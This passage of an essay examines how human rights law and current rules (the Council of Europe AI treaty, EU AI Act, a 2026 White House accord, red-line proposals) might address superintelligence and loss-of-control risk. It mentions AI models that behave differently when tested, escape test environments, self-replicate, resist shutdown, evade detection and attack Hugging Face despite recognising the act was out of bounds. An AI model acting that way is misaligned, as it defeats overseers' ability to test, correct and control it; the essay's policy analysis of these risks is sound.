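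The probability also matters, because the burden on the state has to be proportionate. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at about 3 per cent, or roughly 1 in 2,500 a year if the risk is constant. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. The experts' figure is four times that limit, but the tournament's superforecasters put the chance at 0.38 per cent, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within it.

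Regulators can check the risk from a chemical plant against accident records, but there are no records of AI takeovers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no known method produces estimates good enough to justify restrictions, and that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

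Their objection is much stronger against a ban than against mandatory testing. A disputed but serious warning is a good reason to require companies to test their systems and report what goes wrong, since this costs relatively little and would show whether the warning is right. Human rights law would require better evidence before obliging a state to prohibit a technology. That reading fits the case law, although the European Court has not yet ruled on a risk of this kind.

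### Due diligence

Human rights due diligence means looking for the harm an activity could do to people's rights, preventing or reducing it, and accounting for the result. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that the UN human rights office wants states to require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring once a system is in use. For example, a welfare office that bought fraud-detection software would have to check beforehand whether it wrongly flagged some groups more often, keep checking afterwards, and have a person review the case of anyone it flagged.

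The office says a state should not use a system if it cannot adequately reduce the risk. It names policing, border control, welfare and the armed forces as the most sensitive areas, all of which involve people using AI on other people. The principle could extend to a laboratory training a system it may be unable to control, but the office's advice on welfare is much more developed than its advice on laboratories. García Salamanca writes that the report proposes no binding way to make an unwilling state comply.

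In an interview with UN News (2026), Türk compared AI with medicines. He said that drug companies have to identify a product's risks before they sell it, and that AI companies should assess the effects on human rights when they design, release and market their tools. The comparison is a good argument for testing before sale, but it has limits. Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, which drugs do not do, and AI systems have already harmed outsiders during tests.

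### Rules already on paper

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention, adopted the Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, it covers the whole life of an AI system and requires states to make sure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. States must apply it to public bodies and companies that work for them, but can choose other ways to deal with risks from the rest of the private sector. They may exempt activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence, so it might place no obligations on a state that built a superintelligence to defend itself.

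The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and binds only the parties that ratify it. The European Parliament approved the EU joining the treaty by 455 votes to 101, but member states' governments still had to give final approval, according to Sud.ua's Ukrainian report *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The treaty's definition of AI is broad enough to include a superintelligence, but the treaty does not limit how capable an AI system may be. It requires states only to consider whether certain uses should be banned.

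The EU AI Act applies directly to companies. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes that the Act's bans, in force since February 2025, carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The bans cover practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but none limits how capable a system may be.

The Act also requires human control over high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. People must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore its advice and stop it with a button or similar control. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The duties suit recruitment software well, but they would help much less if disabling the stop button helped a system achieve its goal.

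The Act also has rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would reach that number in less than 12 days. The Act's preamble mentions models that escape human control or copy themselves. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, guard them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model from the EU market.

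These rules come closer than any other binding law to covering superintelligence, but they mainly apply once a company puts a model on the European market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model, and a company could keep such a model off the market indefinitely.

The main new instrument in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads or founders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of these measures. The signatories accept that the steps may become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

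The accord's name is misleading because, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the term now covers even a chatbot on a government website. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition. The accord covers the models most likely to lead to superintelligence in the ordinary sense, and it includes monitoring during training, which the EU's rules handle less well. But it sets no level of ability or misbehaviour at which a company has to stop. A federal task force is also preparing a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the report is due within 120 days of the task force's creation on 4 October, or around the start of February 2027.

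### Red lines and a ban

Türk wants much more than the accord provides. In his September statement, which The Tribune reported two weeks before the signing, he called cooperation among companies an "urgently needed first step" but "nowhere near sufficient".

| Question | White House accord | Türk's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the company from outside? | An auditor or evaluator, with no common test method | Independent experts with access to models, documents and test environments |
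| What follows a serious incident? | The company fixes the problem | The company has to report it, and an independent body can investigate at once |
| May AI build better AI? | No stated limit | Companies restrict this until research has made it safe |
| Who sets the standards? | The companies | States and companies, based on human rights law |
| What if a company does not comply? | No penalty | Its government holds it to account |

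Türk also asked countries that host AI companies or supply them to agree on "red lines", according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). A red line is something that AI must never do, or that nobody may do with it. Türk also said that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its test environment. That would make a poor legal standard, because an escape depends on the security of the environment as well as the AI's abilities. A weak model could count as too powerful because it escaped a badly configured test, like the ones Anthropic ran, while a far more dangerous model contained in a secure laboratory would not.

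The Global Call for AI Red Lines made a similar demand in September 2025. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports that more than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from leading AI companies. The signatories called on governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. The Next Web found that no such agreement existed four months before the deadline.

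Several of the campaign's examples concern present uses, such as mass surveillance and the release of AI that can attack power grids. Others would apply to superintelligence, such as a ban on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission, and a ban on any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it. The shutdown rule is hard to enforce in advance because a developer might discover a violation only when a shutdown failed.

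In October 2025 a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement would lift the ban only once there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

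Inspectors cannot measure whether a half-trained system will become a superintelligence, so a ban would usually limit computing power instead. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, the limit would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years to block the same systems. By then it might also block a lot of harmless research. A ban would also require inspections of companies and of governments that want the technology for their own armies.

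### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare licences and bans on powerful AI to nuclear non-proliferation, and argue that such rules would be hard to enforce because the knowledge and equipment are spreading. They also expect the rules to concentrate power in the few companies allowed to continue developing it, and to make everyone dependent on the same few models.

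They want governments to aim for resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. That means better defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, and competition between many developers. Most of this would be useful even if their view of AI were wrong.

Suppose ten hospitals each rely on an AI system with a 5 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the hospitals use ten unrelated systems, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same system, and any failure affects every hospital at once, the chance is 5 per cent. Patients are far safer with many suppliers, because a hospital that is still working can take patients from one that is not.

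Suppose that any laboratory able to build a superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing control of it. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory loses control is about 3 per cent with three laboratories and 26 per cent with 30. Each additional developer therefore adds to the danger, and no unaffected institution would be left to make up for a failure.

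Resilience is therefore the better aim for harms people can recover from, which include most of those seen so far. The case for restriction depends on whether AI could cause a harm they cannot recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that loss of control would be such a harm, since they expect ordinary safeguards to hold. But even if they are wrong about that, their warning about concentrated power still applies. A ban that exempted one government's secret project could give that government the world's only superintelligence, which is what Davidson and colleagues fear.

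The two sides could still agree on a good deal, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits. These would help regulators stop dangerous projects and also help hospitals cope with faulty ones.

### Could the law bind a superintelligence?

All these rules apply to people and companies. If an AI system acted on its own, lawmakers might want to deter it directly. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, considers penalties such as taking an AI's assets, barring it from certain work, altering it or destroying it.

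Deterrence works if the penalty times the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from breaking the law. In an invented example, an AI trader can gain 10 from an illegal deal and faces a penalty of 50 if caught.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Gain from the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 10 | The AI obeys |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | The AI breaks the law |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10 | The AI breaks the law |

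If a regulator detected 10 per cent of violations, it could compensate by raising the penalty above 100. At 1 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000, and if the AI could hide its conduct completely, no penalty would be large enough. Kolt adds that people may be unable to disable a system more capable than themselves, that its owners may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, and that what deters people may not deter an AI.

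Kolt draws a possible solution from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart observed that many people obey the law because they treat it as a standard for their own conduct, not only because they fear punishment. Most drivers, for example, stop at a red light on an empty road at night. If developers could build AI with this attitude, it would obey the law even where nobody could catch it. It might also respect the purpose of a law instead of looking for gaps in its wording. Kolt quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who imagines telling an AI to maximize profit legally and expects it to find loopholes that people would never notice.

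Researchers call this project legal alignment. They test whether AI agents commit offences such as insider trading or deceptive marketing, and explicitly instructing the agents to follow the law sometimes improves the results. But a superintelligence might avoid obvious offences and commit hidden ones, or behave well only when it recognised a test. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of bounds and carried on, so knowing the rule is not enough. Developers would have to give a system a lasting commitment to the rule, and Kolt considers it an open question whether they can.

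A system that did have this commitment would still inherit the law's faults. Criminal liability often depends on whether somebody had a guilty mind, and negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Billions of AI agents could each make small, lawful decisions that together ruin a market. In a dictatorship, a perfectly law-abiding AI would help enforce unjust laws. Kolt worries that even in a democracy, AI could detect and punish every minor offence, leaving no room for civil disobedience.

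AI may also come to write the laws it is supposed to obey. Kolt points out that several Claude models helped draft the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour. If AI systems also drafted statutes, they might favour rules that suited them, or produce laws too complicated for people to understand or challenge. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law on water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. That law was short and harmless, and the council could have repealed it quickly.
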